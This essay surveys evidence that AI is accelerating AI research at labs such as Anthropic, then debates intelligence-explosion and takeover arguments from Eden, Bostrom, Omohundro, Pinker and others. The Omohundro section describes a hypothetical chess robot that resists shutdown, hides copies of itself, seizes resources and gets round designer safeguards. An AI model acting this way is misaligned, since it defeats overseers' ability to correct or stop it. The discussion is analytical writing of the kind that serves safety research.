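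Most other loops level off quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, which stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, the revisions can make the answers worse. Training each generation of a model on the last one's unfiltered output can also cause "model collapse", in which rarer material gradually disappears from what the models produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no system in use has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. They have a stake in this conclusion, because it fits their theory that sustained self-improvement requires a kind of introspection that current models lack. But the Darwin Gödel Machine is hardly a counterexample, since nobody has shown that its gains continue for long.

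### What the code figures leave out

AI companies often point to the amount of code that AI writes for them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the shared code base each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how large such an overstatement can be. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The figures concern software in general, so they show why a code count should be discounted, but not by how much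 in Anthropic's case.

When AI makes code easy to produce, people also write things they would not have bothered to write before. For this reason, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. A reader objected that this would require a large drop in code quality, even though good companies hold engineers responsible for what they merge. But sound code can still be worth little. For example, an engineer may ask for a chart or a small tool that is useful for one afternoon and that nobody would have spent two days writing by hand.

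Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, drew a stronger conclusion from the eightfold figure. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa argued, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed. Under Kwa's assumption, the gain would still be substantial after a large discount for the rest of a researcher's job, but a count of lines cannot measure whether the code is as good and as concise as before.

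In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

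A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, appeared to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab's view or its circumstances may have changed, but both statements can also be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate, so one can infer little from a steady rise about how much AI contributed. Both accounts come from the company, which has a commercial interest in how its progress looks, and the second is an executive's judgement, not a measurement.

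### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

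| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A doubled pace means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the finding. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which would leave the finding mostly intact.

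The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

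METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, so Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when it began.

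Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible explanation that the material could help other developers move faster. But the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are inputs to the mathematical models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, outside readers cannot check where METR looked for bottlenecks or how thoroughly.

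METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for its data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing investors fast progress, but a report of runaway progress would also attract regulators.

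METR has not always accepted Anthropic's evidence. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR considered the staff survey used in that argument nearly worthless as evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other tests had shown that the model could not do the research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence. The later assessment does too.

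The wording of a later Anthropic report was also misleading. The public version, released in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

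AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR measured how fast test scores rose, which does not show whether new models arrived twice as often. The scores come from well-specified tasks, some of which the best models have nearly exhausted. It is uncertain how the scores relate to messier work.

If the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In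 a simple model that gives these inputs equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easier ideas have already been found.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits, though such reports have the same weaknesses as the survey that METR criticised. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A fourfold gain here means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. That judgement concerned an earlier AI model, so it and the staff reports could both be right for their dates. If the gain is still below fourfold, Cotra's model implies that AI cannot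 explain most of a doubling. In that case, either METR has overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, or Cotra's model is wrong about how much progress depends on labour.

### Loss curves before and after 2026

Another kind of record uses pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

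Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times as much computing power lowers a language model's loss by roughly a tenth. A loss of 2.0 falls to 1.8 with the first tenfold increase and to 1.62 with the next, so each drop is smaller. If the loss suddenly began to fall more steeply, that would therefore be a sign that something other than the usual growth in computing power was lowering it.

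In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued at the end of November 2025 that no such break had appeared, and took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But El Louadi calculated the supposedly observed losses in the paper's graph by applying Kaplan's law to the growth of training compute, rather than using measured losses. The line would have been smooth whatever AI had contributed to research, because the calculation leaves out better algorithms.

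A second graph in the same paper shows annual spending on research and development rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But the maximum score on MMLU is 100 per cent, and leading models were already scoring nearly 90 per cent in 2024, so their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving.

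OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, reports measured losses for its base models, which have only been pretrained, as a measure of how well they predict the company's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The acceleration in OpenAI's record therefore came after El Louadi wrote. The smooth trend was a poor guide to the following year, though the new data do not refute the claim about loss in the years up to 2025.

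The loss record does not show what caused the gains of 2026. People or AI may have found a better method, or OpenAI may have trained much larger models. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and a model that predicts the company's code better is not necessarily better at research. The company wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it does not regard the gains of 2026 as that avalanche.

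On tests of ability, the pace had probably changed earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to data from 2023 onwards and finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. Two straight lines fit best, so progress sped up once and then continued at the new rate. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Human researchers developed that method, so a break in a trend does not by itself show that AI has begun to improve AI.

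### Faster research and compounding improvement

Even an acceleration caused by AI need not lead to an intelligence explosion. If AI doubled the pace of research and then became no more useful, the pace would probably fall back. As Cotra notes, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only as fast as before, so AI has to help more every year just to keep the pace doubled. For improvement to compound, AI's help has to grow even faster.

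TasteVal gives a rough idea of how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI's help to researchers grows by about 9 per cent for each point on the Epoch index, but the loop needs about 15 per cent to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn add the gains from choosing better experiments. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, which makes experimental computing about 15 per cent more productive per point. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that results from one chip apply to a whole company.

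The calculation is very sensitive to the continued role of human researchers. If a third of the spending still goes to them, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, because they do not get better each time the model does. If experiments also take more than about 30 per cent of the spending, the loop does not sustain itself at all. People chose the problems in TasteVal and set the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

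## How the hypothesis is separated from stories of machine revolt

Training loss, time horizons and TasteVal scores measure how fast AI is improving, but not how the improved machines would treat people. Two models that chose the same experiments would get the same TasteVal score even if one loved people and the other hated them. Films have long portrayed advanced machines as robots that shoot at crowds. Writers who want to separate the Singularity from these films disagree about the difference. Some point to the machines' motives, and others to a happy outcome. Some critics deny that the predicted growth in AI capability will happen, or that a clever machine would want power.

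### Eden on films and indifference

In a 2016 report for policymakers, Eden made the fullest attempt to separate the hypothesis from stories of machine revolt. The same report defined the Singularity by acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. At the time, articles on the subject often included a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg.

Eden argues that a film plot is not a scientific hypothesis. Screenwriters need a good fight, and they don't have to explain why a machine would start one. In *The Matrix*, AIs farm human bodies for electricity, which Eden thinks makes no sense because a body yields about as much as a potato and requires far more upkeep. He is kinder to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines behave more rationally. He mainly criticizes people who attack the plot of *The Terminator* and believe they have refuted the Singularity. He accuses articles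 in the Guardian and Ars Technica of attributing such plots to writers who had rejected them.

According to Eden, in nearly all careful accounts of the Singularity, the danger is indifference rather than malevolence. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. Nobody has a reason to build hatred into a machine, and Eden sees no reason to assume that it would appear by itself. This argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because developers have since trained AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of hatred to imitate.

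Eden also concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology. Treaties limit the trade in materials for nuclear weapons, and in 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to suspend some genetic experiments and follow safety rules in others. Isaac Asimov, who invented the "laws of robotics" for his stories, compared them to the handle on a hammer and to the switch that cuts the power when current leaks. For people who want a fantasy to think with, Eden recommends *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless pupil enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016) reports that Yudkowsky also compared AI to this story at a New York University conference.

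The broom illustrates indifference well, but it doesn't fit the comparison to a hammer. Neither a hammer nor a dangerous microbe looks for ways around the controls people place on it. Later in the same report, Eden writes that controlling agents more intelligent than their makers is difficult, if not impossible. If that is right, AI differs from earlier technologies in the way that matters most for safety.

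### The paperclip factory

Eden's main illustration of indifference comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Well-meaning programmers mistakenly design a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People die because they and everything they live on are made of usable material.

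The goal of making paperclips is deliberately silly. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that nobody is likely to give a machine this goal and that it carries no emotional weight. If the machine would instead do anything to cure cancer, readers might start weighing the cure against the harm done.

The paperclip example depends on two assumptions. The first is that great intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine clever enough to redesign the planet would not necessarily recognize that paperclips are a poor use of it. The second is that the machine would keep its goal, which Bostrom defends by comparison with friendship. Someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would resist any change that led to fewer of them, including its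 programmers' attempts to correct their mistake.

By the same reasoning, Bostrom thinks people can rely on a superintelligence that starts out friendly not to discard its friendliness deliberately. The outcome then depends on its first goal, and an error in that goal could be hard to notice. Bostrom also worries about a "false utopia" that people would welcome at first, even though it had destroyed something essential to a good life. Eden imagines a well-meaning machine that decides to keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

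The paperclip factory shows that a disaster without malice is conceivable, but not how likely one is. Developers today train a system on a vast number of examples instead of writing a single top goal into it. This makes the literal paperclip mistake unlikely, but it also makes it harder to know what goals the system has learned.

Unlike Eden, Bostrom argues that superintelligence is "not just another technology", because it could make its own plans, copy itself easily and perhaps defeat any attempt to stop it. He also thinks it might emerge within days of the first machine with roughly human-level intelligence.

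### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, that even a robot built to play chess, which sounds harmless, could be dangerous. He said that unless its designers were very careful, a powerful enough chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

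Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built it. Such a system benefits from improving itself, because a better algorithm helps with every later task, and from making its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would keep driving in circles without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such waste behaves as if it were maximising a "utility function", which gives every outcome a numerical score. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to move towards behaving this way.

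Suppose the chess robot's score is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. If it lets an engineer unplug it, it wins none. It could instead spend the time it would take to play ten games hiding a copy of itself on another computer, where the copy has an even chance of surviving to win the other 990. That gives it an expected 495 wins, so it hides the copy, and neither fear of death nor dislike of the engineer enters the calculation.

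Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) goes further, arguing that if the robot believes the engineer will keep trying to unplug it, killing the engineer may let it play the most chess, since its score counts only chess and includes no penalty for murder. Space, energy and matter are also useful for almost any goal, so the robot has a reason to take them from whoever has them.

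Designers could add the missing values to the score. If the robot loses 2,000 points for hiding a copy, it scores highest by letting the engineer unplug it. But the designers would have to anticipate every kind of resistance, including some that don't look like resistance, such as persuading the engineer to go home early. Omohundro imagines designers who give a machine a revulsion against changing its own code. The machine might then build a separate program to make the changes for it.

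Still, the conclusion doesn't apply to every machine. Eden points out that Omohundro assumes self-improving machines with utility functions, and competitive conditions such as free markets. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that would limit a machine's power, such as using as few resources as possible. The economic theorem also permits any consistent preferences, including a preference for obeying the engineer. So self-preservation isn't inevitable, but many goals would give a capable machine a reason to preserve itself, and its designers would need to supply a stronger reason not to.

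### Pinker, LeCun and the will to dominate

Some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, separate intelligence from the wish for power and conclude that there is little to fear. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else, as human tyrants' goals came from natural selection. He finds it telling that people who predict disaster seldom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or rule the world.

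In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that animals have a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants, whereas AI systems did not evolve by natural selection. They add that even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. According to Business Insider, LeCun later told the Financial Times that fears of extinction were "preposterous" and that films such as *The Terminator* had conditioned people to hold them.

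Pinker and LeCun give good reasons not to expect a robot that resents its servitude or enjoys being in charge. Their arguments are much better than some that the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

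But Bostrom shares their premise that goals are separate from intelligence. He infers from it that a superintelligence could have a deadly goal, while Pinker infers that there is no reason to expect one. Omohundro addresses this difference by arguing that a machine with a harmless goal would protect itself in order to achieve it, even without a survival instinct. Russell made the same point against LeCun with the example of a robot sent for coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead" (quoted in Parlons Futur). Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had debated the subject for years without dealing with this argument.

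As a partial answer, Pinker considers a machine so good at obtaining energy that it tramples on human safety, and replies that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with table saws and food processors. He writes that the objection assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. In 2015 he thought progress was "hype-defyingly slow", and he doubted that anyone would ever have a lasting economic motive to duplicate the human mind. His confidence that machines won't take over therefore rests partly on a forecast of slow progress, which was wrong. Many of the largest AI companies now pursue human-level AI as a concrete goal.

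LeCun can't rely on the same forecast. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, although he thinks current systems understand the physical world less well than animals do. So his claim that people will stay in charge has to hold for very capable machines. The Scientific American article supports this claim mainly by saying that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. It also cites Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human, though many of Asimov's stories are about such laws producing unintended results.

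### The happy Singularity

Some writers also separate the Singularity from a robot revolt by describing it as good news. Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge around 2045, which would leave no opposing side to revolt. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman also expects a merger, but presents it less dramatically. He writes that "the takeoff has started" and calls the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

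Altman explains the calm by how quickly people get used to things. First they are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they are wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. From any point on an exponential curve, the future looks vertical and the past looks flat. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think modern people had fake jobs, though the jobs feel important to those who do them. An enormous change could therefore happen without anyone living through a dramatic moment. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's account, but Kurzweil's curve is smooth too, so the two accounts differ less than the contrast suggests.

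A gradual singularity could still go badly. Altman's plan begins with solving the "alignment problem", which means making sure that AI systems act towards what people really want in the long term. His example of failure is social media feeds, which exploit short-term preferences to keep people scrolling. These feeds have no hostile intentions, and people choose to use them. Altman's optimism therefore depends on solving a problem that he lists as unsolved. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman's essay tries to reassure readers when things will not be fine by default. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reads the essay as claiming that AI is all upside, which is a little unfair, since Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear.

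### Who accepts what

Critics can also dispute the growth claim without addressing the machines' motives. Thorstad, for example, argues that gains in intelligence will shrink, but allows that a takeover might happen without an explosion. More recently, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman has rejected both claims.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in the laboratory. Chemists have made many parts of a cell but have not got them to sustain one another. Similarly, programs that improve their own code are a long way from a system that keeps improving itself without human help. Klainerman also asks what "loss function", the measure of error that training reduces, could have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

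Neither argument is decisive. Growth could accelerate while people were still part of the loop, so AI would not have to become as independent as a living cell. And natural selection produced the people who discovered calculus, even though it favoured only whatever left more descendants.

Klainerman traces the fear of extinction to Vinge's 1983 essay and then spends most of his reply on self-improvement. But Turing and Good had raised such dangers decades before Vinge. More importantly, refuting the intelligence explosion would not show that people will stay in control. Whether an explosion will happen and whether people will stay in control are separate questions, and writers hold all four combinations of answers.

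| | Takes the danger of losing control seriously | Thinks the danger small |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a Singularity** | Bostrom | Kurzweil |
| **Rejects the Singularity** | Jaron Lanier | Klainerman |

Kurzweil belongs in the right-hand column only because he counts the merged machines as part of humanity. Altman expects a Singularity but falls between the columns, since he wants the alignment problem solved first. Pinker belongs with Klainerman. Thorstad belongs in the bottom row, but he takes no firm position on the question that divides the columns. LeCun belongs in the right-hand column but is hard to place in a row.

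The bottom left cell is the hardest to fill. Lanier, a pioneer of the early internet, calls the Singularity an "ultramodern religion", according to Big Think, but he also objects to a growing desire to hand human responsibility to machines, which he thinks are nowhere near human intelligence. His examples are mild, such as letting Netflix choose a film, so they describe takeover only in an early form. Butler's treatise in *Erewhon* would fit better, but no one can be sure that he meant it seriously.

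The novelist Ramez Naam comes close to the same position. In Dvorsky and Naam's debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam says that smarter-than-human AI would be possible but wouldn't deserve a name as grand as "the Singularity". He worries about technology running out of control, and calls corporations semi-autonomous superhuman intelligences that already pursue their own growth. But he thinks society can cope, much as spam filters cope with spam. The futurist George Dvorsky answers that a superintelligence could hack such defences.

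### The Terminator, the factory and the slow handover

The tests give different results on three cases. In the third, a hypothetical electricity company lets AI schedule its power stations because AI does it more cheaply. Other companies follow, the engineers who could do the work by hand retire, and after twenty years nobody can take the job back. The same happens in banking, policing and defence.

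| | *The Terminator* | Paperclip factory | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the machines hate people? | Yes, according to Eden | No | No |
| Do they seek power? | Yes | Yes, as a means | Not necessarily |
| Does it take an intelligence explosion? | Not necessarily | Probably | No |
| Is the outcome bad? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not at first |
| Do people lose control? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The Terminator* fits Eden's test less well than he suggests. In the second film, Skynet starts the war after its operators panic and try to switch it off, the same situation Omohundro's chess robot faces. HAL, the computer in *2001*, also turns on its crew to preserve itself. The motive in these films can be more plausible than the events that follow, since a superintelligence with nuclear missiles would have little need for armed humanoid robots.

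The paperclip factory passes Eden's test but is still a disaster. Pinker's remark about alpha males doesn't apply to it, because the machine seeks power only to make paperclips. Thorstad's criticism does apply, because people would have time to intervene if the factory's intelligence grew slowly.

Nearly all the tests miss the slow handover, because it involves no hatred, no will to dominate and no runaway growth, and each step may look like an improvement. Dvorsky describes a more violent version, in which many narrow but powerful systems, none of them a superintelligence, compete for resources. Eden's comparison with ordinary technology works best for the slow handover, because a law could require the electricity company to keep trained staff and practise running the grid by hand, and no machine would try to get round it.

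### Danger without malice

If Eden is right, the machines in careful accounts of the singularity would be indifferent to humans, unlike Skynet, which is hostile to them. This difference in motive does not reduce the danger, because a person killed by a machine making paperclips is no better off than one killed by Skynet.

The physicist Stephen Hawking distinguished the risk of AI from machine malice in an online question session, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had written that students kept bringing up *The Terminator*, and that the dangers seemed overblown because software has no motives and no evil morality. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the matter, and said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but will still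 flood an anthill that is in the way. Hawking also thought an intelligence explosion might leave machines further above people in intelligence than people are above snails.

Eden considers machines without human emotions a far more serious threat than hostile ones. In some respects an indifferent machine would be worse. The machines that enslave people in *The Matrix* have to keep them alive, while the paperclip factory has no need to.

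Indifference does not always kill, however. Pigeons and rats do well in cities whose inhabitants rarely think about them, while the sea mink died out because people wanted its fur. An indifferent machine would destroy people only if its goal conflicted with their survival and it was powerful enough to win. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will eventually compete with everyone for material, but one whose goal is to make a thousand may compete with no one. Omohundro's argument adds a source of conflict that many goals share, which is that people might switch the machine off.

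The likelihood of such a conflict is disputed. Hawking expected human-level AI to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Mounk that if anyone builds a superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies. Going from Hawking's view to Soares's also requires believing that developers will probably fail to give the machine acceptable goals and that nobody could stop the machine afterwards. The machine's lack of hatred neither supports nor weakens those claims.

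The distinction affects what people should look for. Brian Jackson, the research director who commented on the Hugging Face attack, found it reassuring that the models had not set their own goals and were only trying to complete a task people had given them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the models rebelled, but it is less reassuring about the danger Hawking described, since the paperclip factory is also completing its task.

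### The Luddite Award

Two months after Hawking's answers appeared, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, nominated him for its annual Luddite Award for hostility to technology. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. ITIF (2015) called its ten nominees the "worst of the year's worst innovation killers". They included states that had banned red-light cameras, campaigners against "killer robots", and "alarmists" such as Hawking and Musk who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The alarmists won the public vote with 27 per cent.

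Explaining the award, Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, said that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI (ITIF, 2016). He objected to their words because he thought talk such as Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less research, and society would then lose the jobs and higher wages that AI could bring.

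Eden answers that such attacks deny the legitimacy of the debate instead of taking part in it. These attacks give the impression that experts disagree about whether the subject matters at all, when they actually disagree about much subtler questions. Eden adds that the charge implicitly covers some of the greatest figures in computer science. Russell and Tegmark (2015) name two of them in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*: Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory. Russell and Tegmark also point out that biologists and chemists supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming biology or chemistry. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, the journal Nature also defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking.

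The label fits Bostrom, who originated the paperclip example, even less well. His 2003 paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

Atkinson's argument about funding doesn't depend on the label, because a warning can do harm even if the person who gives it loves technology. But the harm he predicted did not occur. Russell and Tegmark noted at the time that investment in AI had risen to a record during two years of public worry, and it has grown enormously since. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and both companies went on building more powerful systems. A critic could now complain instead that the warnings barely slowed AI development.

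In January 2025 AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research, gave Russell a $25,000 prize for work that benefits humanity, citing his leadership in creating the field of AI safety. Its announcement, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), describes the core problem as a highly capable machine whose objectives conflict with humanity's interests, and credits Turing and Wiener with noticing it.

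## The view that the Singularity is itself an apocalyptic belief

Eden treats the Singularity as a hypothesis and *The Terminator* as a story. Some scholars of religion reject this division because they think the best-known books about the Singularity also tell a story. In this story, which is about two thousand years old, the present world is painful and will soon end, a perfect world will replace it, and people will receive new bodies to live in it. The scholars' main examples, from Moravec and Kurzweil, contain no hostile machines. Both writers look forward to what machines will do.

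### Geraci's parallels

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the fullest comparison. He lists the features that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses share, then looks for each of them in popular books about AI. Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that an apocalypse is, strictly speaking, a text that reports a divine revelation, though most people now use the word for the end of the world. The ancient texts include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch. The modern ones are mainly two books by Moravec, *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*.

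Geraci's 2008 paper "Apocalyptic AI" names three features of apocalyptic belief. His 2010 book of the same title adds a fourth, the division of the world into two opposed parts.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
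| A new world, coming soon | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Intelligence spreads through the universe |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines ("uploading") |

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) cites the passages behind these parallels. Moravec expresses alienation when he writes that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of a person's death. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise with a "spiritual body", and Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment, "a virtual body will do just fine". The order of events is similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces heaven and earth. In Moravec's books, robots first give people a life of "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and people leave their bodies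 behind only later. Moravec and Kurzweil also both expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

Some of these parallels are much better evidence of borrowing than others. Almost everyone dislikes forgetting things and dying, so the complaint about the body need not come from the Bible. The match between evil powers and slow brains is loose, because evil powers are an enemy who wants people to suffer. The resurrection of the dead is better evidence, because the argument for the Singularity doesn't need it and growth in computing speed doesn't lead to it. The influence of a culture full of Christian ideas is a plausible explanation for its inclusion. Grief is also plausible, since Kurzweil has often spoken of wanting to recreate his dead father.

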